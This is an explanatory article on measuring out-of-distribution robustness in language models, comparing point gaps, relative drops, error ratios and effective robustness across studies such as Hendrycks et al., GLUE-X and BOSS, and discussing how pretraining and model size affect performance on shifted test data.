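# Pretraining, scale and out-of-distribution gaps in language models

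## How an out-of-distribution gap is measured

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. People use it for particular tasks, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable or finding the answer to a question in a news article. Developers usually test a model on examples from the same source as the examples used to train it for the task. When the model is used on text from other sources, its score usually falls, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes by nearly half. Researchers in natural language processing study this drop as out-of-distribution robustness, and much of their disagreement is about how to measure it.

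In sentiment classification, a model must label a text positive, negative or neutral. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, trained the model T5-large on Amazon reviews from 29 categories of goods. It scored 90.94 on Amazon reviews it had not trained on, but 49.90 on tweets with the same three labels and no further training. Tweets are much shorter than product reviews, and a complaint about a football match uses different words from a complaint about a broken item.

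In statistics, a distribution is the pool from which examples come, with its own mix of words, topics and labels. The Amazon test is in-distribution (ID) because its data come from the same source as the data used to train the model on the task. The tweets are out-of-distribution (OOD) because the text comes from a different source, genre, period or group of users, although the task is the same.

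T5-large's developers had already pretrained it before it was used on the Amazon reviews. Pretraining is the first, general training on large amounts of text, before anyone fits the model to a task. Training it further on labelled reviews is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights (also called parameters), the internal numbers that determine its output. In prompting, the user writes instructions, with or without a few solved examples, and the model answers from these without any change to its weights.

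"Scale" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, and one can change without the other. BERT, an early pretrained model, has Base and Large versions that differ in number of parameters but were pretrained on the same text. RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, differs from BERT Large mainly in having more pretraining data.

Prompting makes the ID/OOD boundary harder to define. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) count a prompted model as facing a shift when the solved examples in its prompt come from a different source than the test item. A prompt with no examples has no such source to compare. The pretraining text may well have contained tweets, so "OOD" here means unlike the task data, not necessarily unlike everything the model trained on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects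 on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the definition is less clear-cut in language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because the natural distribution of language is hard to specify.

### Point gap, relative drop and error ratio

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

point gap = ID score − OOD score

An out-of-distribution gap is a model's score on the standard test minus its score on the shifted one. For T5-large on tweets, it is 41.04 points. The size of the gap is a poor guide to which model to use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model that scores 80 on the standard test and 75 on the shifted one, and another that scores 90 and 76. The gaps are 5 and 14 points, so they would call the first model more robust. The second is still the better one to deploy, because it scores higher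 on both tests.

The same number of points can also matter more to a weak model than to a strong one, which is the reason for dividing:

relative drop = (ID score − OOD score) / ID score

*Too Big to Fool* (2024), which compares accuracy before and after an experimental change, gives the example of falls from 80 to 75 and from 60 to 55. Both are 5 points, but relative to the starting score, the drops are 6.25% and 8.33%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rank models by relative drop in *GLUE-X*. Their best model, ELECTRA-large, averages 89.18 ID and 74.62 OOD, a loss of 14.56 points and a relative drop of 16.33%. Papers often print a relative drop with only a percent sign, so readers can easily mistake it for a drop in points.

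Dividing by the ID score also treats zero as the baseline, although random guessing rarely scores zero. If the three sentiment labels were equally common, guessing would score about 33. T5-large's score is 45% lower on the tweets, but its margin over guessing would be 71% lower.

A third option compares mistakes:

error ratio = (100 − OOD score) / (100 − ID score)

T5-large has an error of about 9 on reviews and 50 on tweets, so its error on tweets is 5.5 times its error on reviews. This ratio can move in the opposite direction to the other two measures, as two hypothetical models show.

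| | ID score | OOD score | Point gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% | 2.0 |
| Newer model | 95 | 88 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.4 |

The gap has narrowed in points, but the newer model's errors are more concentrated on unfamiliar text than the older one's were. Near the top of the scale, the gap in points can't be very large, and the ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small. The ratio also makes sense only for scores that have a natural maximum and count something like correct answers.

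### Harder test or weaker transfer?

All three measures compare scores on two different tests, which may not be equally hard. After training on Amazon reviews, T5-large scored 95.63 on a second collection of product reviews and 92.69 on IMDb film reviews, both higher than its score on the Amazon test. The training presumably did not prepare it better for film reviews than for Amazon reviews, but the other two tests have no neutral label, which probably made them easier.

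Calderon and colleagues make the point with a thought experiment. A model trained on source A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the point gap is 15 either way. Now train a second model on B and suppose it scores 80 on B; train a third on C and suppose it scores 70 on C. On B, the model from A falls 5 points short of what training on B would have achieved. On C it does 5 points better than the model that trained there, and it is hard to call that a failure to generalise. The comparison that separates the two cases holds the test fixed and changes the training source:

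same-test gap = score of a model trained on the test's own source − score of a model trained elsewhere

Calderon and colleagues call this the target drop, and the point gap the source drop. A little algebra links them:

point gap = same-test gap + (ID score on the old source − ID score on the new source)

The term in brackets, the difference in difficulty, does not measure transfer, because each of its scores comes from a model tested on data from the source it was trained on. It can still account for most of the variation in the point gap. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts across seven tasks. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the point gap and 6% of the variation in the same-test gap. For question generation, the figures were 96%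 and 2%. For sentiment analysis they were closer, at 34% and 8%.

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares models across seven datasets. One of them, ReCoRD, tests reading comprehension on news articles. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into CNN and Daily Mail articles, and scored each model by the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

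| BERT Base | Tested on CNN | Tested on Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CNN | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| Trained on Daily Mail | 51.8 | 48.2 |

The model trained on CNN (top row) appears to lose 6.5 points when it moves to the Daily Mail test, while the model trained on the Daily Mail (bottom row) appears to gain 3.6 points when it moves to the CNN test. Neither figure is a good measure of how well BERT generalises, because the Daily Mail test is harder for BERT Base whichever source it trained on. Comparing the two models on the same test gives gaps of only 1.5 points on the Daily Mail and 1.4 on CNN. The other 5 points of the apparent loss come from the difference in test difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point in their caption, describing performance as "closely tethered to the test dataset". The table has one score per cell and no error bars, so gaps as small as 1.5 points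 could partly be noise.

The choice of measure also affects conclusions about better models. In the ReCoRD table, the point gap from CNN to the Daily Mail is 6.5 to 10.2 for the four weaker models but slightly negative for RoBERTa, which scores 71.5 on CNN and 72.2 on the Daily Mail. This suggests an improvement of seven points or more, but the same-test gap on the Daily Mail is at most 1.9 for the weaker models and 0.8 for RoBERTa. Most of the change in the point gap occurs because the Daily Mail questions are no longer harder for RoBERTa, even when it is trained on the Daily Mail itself. Difficulty therefore depends on both the test and the model, so no fixed correction for it will work.

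The same-test gap has its own drawbacks. It requires labelled training data from the new source, preferably as much as from the old one, and practitioners often lack such data. Two equally bad models would also have a gap of zero. And the model trained on the test's own source may score higher partly because it uses spurious cues, patterns that predict the label in one dataset but not in general. Part of the gap would then reflect the other model not having learned those cues, which isn't a defect.

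When no second model is available, human performance can serve as a rough check. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected new test questions for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They repeated the original procedure and changed only the source of the passages. The models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about a thousand questions per test set themselves, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Difficulty for humans therefore explains little of the models' loss. It may explain more when the question-writing procedure also changes, since human scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a dataset built from CNN articles,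 differ by 10 points. The check is rough because a test can be easy for people and hard for a model for reasons unrelated to the model's training data.

### Effective robustness

Even on well-matched tests, the gap in points often shrinks because models get better at the original task. In Miller and colleagues' data, each extra F1 point on SQuAD went with 1.36 extra points on the Amazon questions. A model that followed this trend as it improved on Wikipedia text would narrow its gap without being unusually good at handling unfamiliar text. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern in image classifiers, where each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for one standard image collection and 1.1 for another.

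Taori and colleagues therefore proposed asking how far a model's OOD score lies above what its ID score would lead one to expect. They called this effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD score − β(ID score)

Here β is a trend fitted to a set of ordinary models. The recipe is to score many such models on both tests, plot OOD score against ID score, and fit a line. Because scores cannot pass 100%, the line is straighter after a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), with x as a fraction. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the trend out as

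β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line and expit undoes the logit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that w is 1 and b is −0.6. A model with an ID score of 80 should then score 68.7 OOD, and a model with 90 should score 83.2. Of Taori and colleagues' two imaginary models, the one that went from 80 to 75 lies 6.3 points above the trend, and the one that went from 90 to 76 lies 7.2 below it.

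The measure requires a trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found very tight trends on many image datasets, and the line did not move when they varied model size, training time or the amount of training data. They also found exceptions. Among models with 95% ID accuracy on slides of breast tissue, accuracy on slides from an unfamiliar hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes cases where the models with the best ID scores do not have the best OOD scores, so choosing a model by ID score would be a mistake. The trend can also curve on challenge sets, which are deliberately hard and often built from examples that earlier models got wrong. Taori and colleagues saw this on a set of images that one model had misclassified,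 where weaker models scored near chance and stronger ones improved steeply.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models. They used SQuAD as the ID test and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD tests, and fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models. Prompted models lay well above it. But the best model prompted with solved examples had an OOD score similar to that of the best fine-tuned model, which scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The prompted model's advantage in effective robustness therefore came from its lower ID score. High effective robustness is of little value on its own. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), an ideal model must also have a high absolute OOD score.

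Robustness is harder to compare when models have different training data. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two collections, ImageNet and YFCC, using a third test set as OOD. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC was. Models score lower on an ID test from a collection they weren't trained on, which lowers their expected OOD score and makes their actual OOD score look better by comparison. Shi and colleagues propose predicting the OOD score from both ID tests at once. The same concern applies to a language model that answers SQuAD questions without ever training on SQuAD, but it is much less obvious which ID tests to use.

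A statement such as "larger models are more robust" combines three questions: whether the OOD score rises, whether the gap narrows (and by which measure), and what causes the change. The first two can have different answers. Between Taori and colleagues' two hypothetical models, the OOD score rises by 1 point while the gap in points widens by 9. Comparing BERT Base with RoBERTa cannot establish the cause of a change, because the two differ in both number of parameters and pretraining data. Comparing BERT Base with BERT Large holds the pretraining text fixed and comes much closer to isolating the effect of size.

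## Fine-tuned models, 2020 to 2022: pretraining helped, size alone did little

By 2020, pretrained models had overtaken older methods on many standard language tests. Researchers also knew that these models can rely heavily on spurious cues, which are less likely to appear in text from a new source, so it was unclear whether the models would still do better on such text. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with thirteen models and seven datasets. The results are dated, and the models are tiny by current standards (BERT Large has 335 million parameters), but the study remains useful because its appendix lists individual scores, which lets readers examine pretraining and size separately.

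### What pretraining changed

The simplest of the thirteen was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text and ignores their order. Others started from word2vec or GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words and are derived from large text collections. These models combined the vectors for the words in a text by averaging them or by using an LSTM or a ConvNet, two older types of neural network. The newest models were Transformers, the type of network behind BERT, RoBERTa and most later language models.

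Hendrycks and colleagues created distribution shifts by splitting a dataset by source or by pairing two similar datasets. For sentiment, they used short reviews by film critics (SST-2), longer reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb), restaurant reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon. The other tasks were natural language inference (MNLI), reading comprehension (ReCoRD, built from CNN and Daily Mail articles) and sentence similarity (STS-B). In STS-B, a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and human ratings, times 100.

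Sentence similarity gave the sharpest contrast. These are the scores of models trained on image captions:

| Model | Image captions (ID) | Video captions (OOD) | Point gap | Same-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, averaged | 61.4 | 11.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| word2vec LSTM | 75.7 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 47.6 |
| word2vec ConvNet | 81.8 | 62.0 | 19.8 | 23.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 89.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 | 94.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

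Hendrycks and colleagues say the LSTM declined by over 35%, but that figure is in points, and the relative drop is 49%. The same-test gaps differ just as widely between old and new models, so a harder test cannot explain the difference here.

On film reviews, whether BERT Base loses fewer points than the word2vec ConvNet depends on the training dataset. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, both models lose 4.4 points, although BERT scores 6.5 points higher on IMDb. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, BERT Base loses 4.3 points, the ConvNet 8.0 and the word2vec LSTM 26.3.

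On Yelp, older and newer models lose similar amounts when the type of restaurant changes. Averaged over twelve shifts between reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, BERT Base and the word2vec LSTM each lose 0.8 points, and even the bag-of-words model loses only 2.5. BERT Base still scores 2.7 points higher than the LSTM on both familiar and unfamiliar cuisines. Nearly all the Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews, so a difference of a point or two between single scores means little. For MNLI and Amazon, the appendix covers only pretrained models. Their losses are small, except between very different Amazon categories such as baby clothing and music, but without an older model for comparison, the small losses can't be attributed to pretraining.

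### BERT Base against BERT Large

BERT Large has three times as many parameters as BERT Base, and RoBERTa is about the size of BERT Large. The next table gives each model's point gap, with its OOD score in brackets, for the similarity and film-review shifts.

| Training source → test source | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 2.3 (89.5) | 2.3 (90.5) | −0.1 (94.3) |
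| Video captions → image captions | 6.6 (85.8) | 7.1 (86.8) | 4.6 (90.4) |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | 17.1 (69.9) | 24.7 (63.6) | 15.8 (75.5) |
| News paraphrases → headlines | 5.8 (73.0) | 9.9 (71.7) | 2.9 (83.9) |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 4.4 (87.5) | 5.3 (88.3) | 2.8 (92.8) |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 4.3 (87.6) | 4.3 (88.6) | 3.4 (91.0) |

BERT Large drops at least as much as BERT Base in all six shifts. The same-test gap shows the same pattern, so unequal test difficulty is not the reason. BERT Large has the higher OOD score in four of the six, by about a point each time, but it gained at least as much on the ID test, so the gap did not close. The large loss from headlines to news paraphrases may be unreliable, since each cell has only one score and a single bad fine-tuning run could have produced it. On MNLI the two models' gaps differ by about a tenth of a point, while BERT Large scores two to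 three points higher on both OOD genres. On Yelp their average losses are 0.8 and 0.9.

In all six shifts, RoBERTa's score drops less than BERT Large's, and its OOD score is higher. On Yelp it has no such advantage, with an average loss of 0.9. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger and more diverse pretraining data, which they call "one of the largest differences" between the two models. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that data matters more than size.

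They also report that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT, a distilled BERT, loses 1.9 points on MNLI's letters, where BERT Base gains 0.9. But on Yelp, DistilBERT gains half a point on average, while BERT Base loses 0.8.

### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the explanation that pretrained models show a smaller drop simply because they are more accurate, and their IMDb results support them. On in-distribution IMDb reviews, the three models are within a point of each other, with the word2vec ConvNet scoring 91.0, the GloVe LSTM 91.3 and BERT Base 91.8. On out-of-distribution SST-2 reviews, they score 83.0, 79.9 and 87.6, which puts BERT at least 4.6 points ahead of the other two.

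The amount of pretraining text is another possible explanation, though the paper itself gives evidence against it. BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and GloVe on about 840 billion, yet the GloVe models were less robust. Token count alone therefore can't explain robustness, but more text might still help a model that can use it. GloVe stores one fixed vector per word, whatever sentence the word appears in, which limits what it can gain from more text. RoBERTa's lead over BERT Large is better evidence on quantity, because the two models are of the same kind.

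Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that self-supervised training, in which a model learns from raw text without human labels, may itself help. But word2vec and GloVe learn from raw text too, and the study doesn't include a Transformer with BERT's architecture and no pretraining, which would isolate the effect of pretraining. On sentence similarity, the older models encode each sentence separately and then compare the two results with a fixed formula, whereas standard BERT fine-tuning gives the network both sentences at once. This may explain some of the 35-point difference between the LSTM's drop and BERT's.

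Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, offer a more specific mechanism. In natural language inference data, two sentences that share many words are usually labelled "entailment", so word overlap is a spurious cue. A few training examples break this pattern. They found that pretrained models are robust because they generalise from these counterexamples, and that they do as badly as models trained from scratch when the counterexamples are scarce. On this account, pretraining helps a model learn more from the variety in its fine-tuning data but cannot make up for missing variety.

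### GLUE-X and the choice of measure

Yang and colleagues compared pretrained models more broadly using GLUE-X. It keeps the original training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and adds 15 OOD test sets. The 19 models they fine-tuned lost an average of 20.05% of their ID score on these sets.

CoLA accounts for almost a third of the total loss over the eight tasks for ELECTRA-large, the best model. The task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and Yang and colleagues built its OOD test from school English exams. One unacceptable item is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." ELECTRA-large scores 74.33 on the original CoLA test and 37.85 on the exam questions. Leaving CoLA out would cut the model's relative drop from 16.33% to 12.5%.

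Seven families of models appear in more than one size. In every family the largest version has a higher OOD score than the smallest, by between 1.7 and 9.6 points. The point gap shrinks by less than 2 points in all seven, and by almost nothing for T5:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ID score | OOD score | Point gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 61 | 80.35 | 65.43 | 14.92 | 18.57% | 1.76 |
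| T5-base | 223 | 85.92 | 70.05 | 15.87 | 18.47% | 2.13 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.70 | 72.81 | 14.89 | 16.98% | 2.21 |

The same scores can support different conclusions about size and robustness, depending on the measure. The relative drop suggests that larger models are more robust, the point gap suggests that size makes no difference, and the error ratio suggests that larger models are less robust. T5-large is plainly the best of the three models to use on unfamiliar text, and it improved on familiar text by about the same number of points.

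The error ratios are rough because the GLUE-X averages mix accuracy with correlations, and 100 minus a correlation is not an error rate. But MNLI, which is scored on accuracy alone, shows the same pattern, so it is not just a product of the averaging. From T5-small to T5-large, the point gap on MNLI goes from 12.2 to 12.5, while the error ratio rises from 1.71 to 2.12. The error ratio computed from the averages also rises from the smallest to the largest version in all seven model families.

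Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more than the number of parameters. T5-small, for example, has a smaller relative drop than BERT-large (18.57% against 20.97%) with less than a fifth of the parameters. They attribute this to architecture, but the model families also differ in pretraining text and training method, and the GLUE-X results can't separate these effects. A higher ID score also doesn't always mean a higher OOD score. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, RoBERTa-large scores higher than T5-small on the original test (92.36 against 89.13) but lower on the OOD tests (65.19 against 71.63).

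### People on the same tests

Yang and colleagues hired annotators to find out how much of the loss comes from harder tests. After receiving instructions and a few ID examples, the annotators labeled 1,000 items from each OOD dataset. They averaged 80.14, against 74.62 for ELECTRA-large. The paper reports average human performance of 87.10 on the ID tests, so people lose about 7 points, while the best model loses 14.6. Harder tests could account for a good part of the models' drop. Nearly half of the human lead over ELECTRA-large comes from CoLA's exam questions, where people score only 58.98 but still beat the model by 21 points.

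The paper's human scores are inconsistent. Two tables give different scores for the same three tasks (78.46 and 85.43 on paraphrased questions, for example) but list the same average, 80.14. The scores in the second table actually average 81.3, which is the figure in the introduction of another version of the paper. The reported human lead of 6.69% fits that higher average. With 80.14, the lead is 5.5 points. According to a footnote, the authors were still adjusting the human scores for these three tasks. Humans lead on average either way, but the size of their lead is uncertain by more than a point.

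The comparison with prompted models has a different problem, which is that it mixes relative drops with drops in percentage points. Yang and colleagues compare the relative human drop of 7.82% with drops of about 11.5% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models that they prompted with solved examples. The 11.5 figure is in percentage points, and the equivalent relative drops are about 15%.

### Comparing sizes at equal ID scores

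A larger model might be more robust because it needs fewer training examples to reach a given ID score, and so is less exposed to the peculiarities of one dataset. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this on 14 datasets for sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question answering. They fine-tuned each model on training sets of many sizes and traced how its OOD score changed with its ID score. They could then compare the OOD scores of models with the same ID score, which is a way to measure effective robustness.

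To test the effect of size, they compared five BERT models, from the two-layer "Tiny" to the 24-layer BERT Large. The larger models needed fewer examples on every task. At equal in-distribution scores, however, they did better on unfamiliar data only in sentiment analysis, and the average for the other two tasks hardly changed. To test the effect of data, they compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. More pretraining text improved average robustness in sentiment analysis and natural language inference. It did not improve the average in question answering, though it helped on one test set of biomedical questions. More data therefore helped somewhat more than larger size, but neither improved average robustness on all three tasks.

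These results also weaken the best-known evidence on size. That evidence is a chart from Hendrycks and colleagues in which bigger BERT and ALBERT models do not close the gap, but it covers only one shift, from SST-2 to IMDb. Liu and colleagues found that this shift is unusual. Models fine-tuned on SST-2's single sentences have to handle IMDb's whole paragraphs, and extra parameters do not help with the much longer texts. Size did help in their sentiment experiments overall. The other shifts in the appendix and Liu and colleagues' own results for the other two tasks are stronger evidence that size alone does little.

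Later work confirms that results depend heavily on the test set. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT models on 128 examples from SNLI, another inference dataset. When model size increased from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, the ID score rose from 94.2 to 96.1. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 78.6 to 86.0, which narrowed the gap by more than 5 points. Accuracy on PAWS stayed at chance, about 50%. Boglioni and colleagues also found no consistent pattern in whether a model that beats expectations on one OOD test does so on another.

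Model size can matter more for transfer than ID scores suggest. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, the larger models' advantage was 0.014 and 0.026 on the ID benchmark, on the study's scale, but 0.104 and 0.172 on unseen experiments. The task is very different from those in GLUE-X, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier findings, but it is evidence against treating them as a general rule about size.

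### Noisy labels

A model with a smaller OOD gap can still be vulnerable to other problems with its data, such as wrong training labels. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) took ten of the models from the 2020 comparison and flipped some of the training labels, so that favourable reviews counted as unfavourable and vice versa. They used SST-2 and IMDb and left the evaluation data unchanged. With 30% of labels flipped, the best Transformer score fell from 94.25 to 80.39, and the best LSTM score fell from 86.25 to 82.93.

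This experiment measures resistance to wrong labels, not to unfamiliar text, and its numbers are unreliable. The Transformer scores before and after come from different models, RoBERTa and BERT Base. The appendix also has two tables whose accuracies differ widely. At 30% noise, RoBERTa scores 88.65 in one and 69.75 in the other, and with the higher score it would still beat the LSTM.

Other studies of BERT point the other way. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes it as "extremely robust" to label noise. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) agrees when researchers inject the noise at random, as Mishra and colleagues did, but finds that BERT can be vulnerable to errors from weak supervision, in which automatic methods assign the labels. It also warns that BERT memorises the wrong labels if training goes on long enough, so results can depend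 on when training stops.

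## Harder test sets and the choice of test: BOSS and its critics

On Yelp reviews, BERT Base lost less than a point when the type of restaurant changed, and so did a much older LSTM. A test on which every model does well can't separate robust models from fragile ones. Yuan and colleagues reviewed the pairs of training and test sets in earlier studies and concluded that the shifts were commonly too easy. They also criticised GLUE-X for picking datasets mainly by popularity. Their alternative, BOSS, covers five tasks with 20 datasets. Each task has one dataset for training and ID testing, and three for OOD testing.

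### How Yuan and colleagues chose the tests

According to the project's code page, *ood nlp*, the researchers first chose the ID dataset, which had to be large and varied enough to teach a model the task. They used MNLI, which has ten genres of written and spoken English, for natural language inference. They used SQuAD, the largest of the Wikipedia-based candidates, for question answering.

Next they looked for OOD datasets from other sources. They compared the candidates using SimCSE, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, and generally dropped those that were too similar to the ID set or shared a source with another dataset. They then fine-tuned a model on the ID set, tested it on the candidates, and preferred those on which its score fell most.

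This last step determined the test sets for toxicity detection, in which a model labels online comments as toxic or benign. The model scored 87.15 on the ID set, Civil Comments. Four candidates remained for three places. The model scored 80.43 on one of them, posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and 57.47, 63.77 and 68.83 on the others, so the researchers dropped Stormfront as the easiest.

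For sentiment analysis, BOSS leaves out IMDb, on which T5-large scored slightly higher than on its in-distribution Amazon test. It includes SemEval, a dataset of tweets, and DynaSent, a collection of sentences meant to fool sentiment models. T5-large scored 41 points lower on SemEval than on Amazon, and nearly 44 points lower on DynaSent. If IMDb were the only OOD test, the model would appear to have no gap.

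The other four tasks show the same effect. Each gap in the next table is an average, either over the datasets in BOSS or over the candidates that Yuan and colleagues tested and left out.

| Task and ID set | ID score | Average point gap, in BOSS | Average point gap, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (Civil Comments) | 87.15 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 89.40 | 43.9 | 13.4 |
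| Finding names in text (Few-NERD) | 79.89 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 93.14 | 42.3 | 17.9 |

The large gaps on BOSS are therefore partly a result of how its test sets were chosen. That choice is reasonable for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but a 40-point gap on BOSS does not predict how much a model's performance will drop on other unfamiliar text.

Distance from the training data, which OOD tests should have, doesn't explain the choice of question-answering sets in BOSS. By SimCSE score, the candidate least similar to SQuAD was SQuAD Shifts, the new questions that Miller and colleagues collected. Yuan and colleagues left it out because their model still scored 89.02 on it. They included the most similar candidate, AdvQA, on which the model scored 51.19. AdvQA consists of questions that people wrote about SQuAD passages to defeat existing models. It is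 more a challenge set than a change of source, and BOSS mixes the two kinds of test.

Challenge sets also have defects. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to filter easy examples out of test sets. The filtered tests were harder for every model, but the ranking of models depended heavily on which one had done the filtering. The filtering also kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Smaller experiments on AdvQA and on ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote in rounds to fool models, gave similar results. The model the writers had tried to fool was put at the greatest disadvantage.

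### How ID and OOD scores move together

Yuan and colleagues also plotted OOD scores against ID scores. To get models of varying quality, they changed the model size and the number of training steps, training examples and weights updated during fine-tuning.

In the simplest pattern, the points lie on a rising straight line. This is what they found for finding names in text and for two of the toxicity tests. Better ID scores go with better OOD scores, but that doesn't settle what happens to the gap. Suppose the line is

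OOD score = a + b × ID score

Subtracting this from the ID score gives

point gap = (1 − b) × ID score − a

Each extra ID point adds b points to the OOD score and 1 − b points to the gap. If b is between 0 and 1, both go up. If b is 0.6, a model that gains 10 ID points also gains 6 OOD points, and its gap widens by 4 points. The gap narrows only when b is above 1, as it was for the Amazon questions in Miller and colleagues' data.

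The relative drop and the point gap can move in opposite directions here. On a line with slope b = 0.9 and intercept a = −5, a model that scores 70 ID scores 58 OOD, and one that scores 90 ID scores 76 OOD. The point gap grows from 12 to 14, while the relative drop falls from 17.1% to 15.6%.

On the two toxicity tests, the line has a slope below 1 and crosses the diagonal where ID and OOD scores are equal. Weak models therefore score higher on the OOD test than on the ID test, and strong models score lower.

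For question answering, OOD scores rise slowly with ID scores at first, then steeply past a certain ID score. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn spurious cues first and the task itself later. For natural language inference, OOD scores fall before they rise, which gives a V-shaped plot. They suggest that middling models become good at a distracting task, such as spotting words that two sentences share, which stronger models learn to ignore. Both explanations are plausible, but the plots don't test them. The researchers also removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer, so the exact shapes deserve some caution.

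In one plot, models that do better on Civil Comments do consistently worse on AdvCivil, a test that Yuan and colleagues made by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments. They attribute this to spurious cues that help on the original comments but fail on the altered ones.

The mix of labels may be a simpler explanation. T0-3B, prompted without examples, scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 80.92 on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, another prompted model, scored 89.70 and 20.17. In a task with two labels, these scores suggest that T0-3B calls nearly everything toxic and LLaMA-7B calls nearly everything benign. If so, about nine in ten Civil Comments items are benign and about four in five AdvCivil items are toxic. A model that became more likely to answer "benign" would then gain on Civil Comments and lose on AdvCivil, whatever cues it relied on.

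### A larger T5

Yuan and colleagues also used BOSS to compare models by size, fine-tuning T5-3B, which has 2.8 billion parameters, on the same data as T5-large. WANLI, in the table below, consists of inference examples that a language model generated and people revised. ContractNLI uses legal contracts, and SearchQA pairs quiz questions with search results.

| Training set → test set | OOD score, T5-large | OOD score, T5-3B | Point gap, T5-large | Point gap, T5-3B |
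|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → ANLI | 36.19 | 45.97 | 53.2 | 44.7 |
| MNLI → ContractNLI | 37.06 | 44.57 | 52.3 | 46.1 |
| MNLI → WANLI | 63.32 | 65.16 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| SQuAD → AdvQA | 51.19 | 57.48 | 42.0 | 36.9 |
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 63.77 | 66.40 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| SQuAD → SearchQA | 37.47 | 34.75 | 55.7 | 59.6 |

Across all 12 shifts, including sentiment and toxicity, the gap narrows in ten and widens in two, and the average gap falls from 35.9 to 33.4 points. ID scores barely change, so almost all of the improvement comes from better OOD scores. These results favor larger models somewhat more than the T5 results in GLUE-X, where the gap stayed the same. But ANLI and ContractNLI account for half of the improvement, and T5-large was hardly better than guessing on ANLI, which has three labels.

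The size difference between T5-3B and the smaller model is unclear. The paper's October 2023 revision labels the smaller model T5-large in table captions but attributes the same scores to T5-base when describing a later experiment. T5-3B has about four times as many parameters as T5-large and nearly 13 times as many as T5-base. The smaller model's toxicity scores also differ between two tables (57.47 and 50.67 on AdvCivil), although the gap narrows with either set.

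Changing the fine-tuning method helped less than using the larger model. Yuan and colleagues tried five methods meant to improve robustness. The best was FreeLB, which adds small disturbances to the input during training. It helped on more than half of the datasets but did not change the scores on ANLI and AdvQA.

### Prompted models on BOSS

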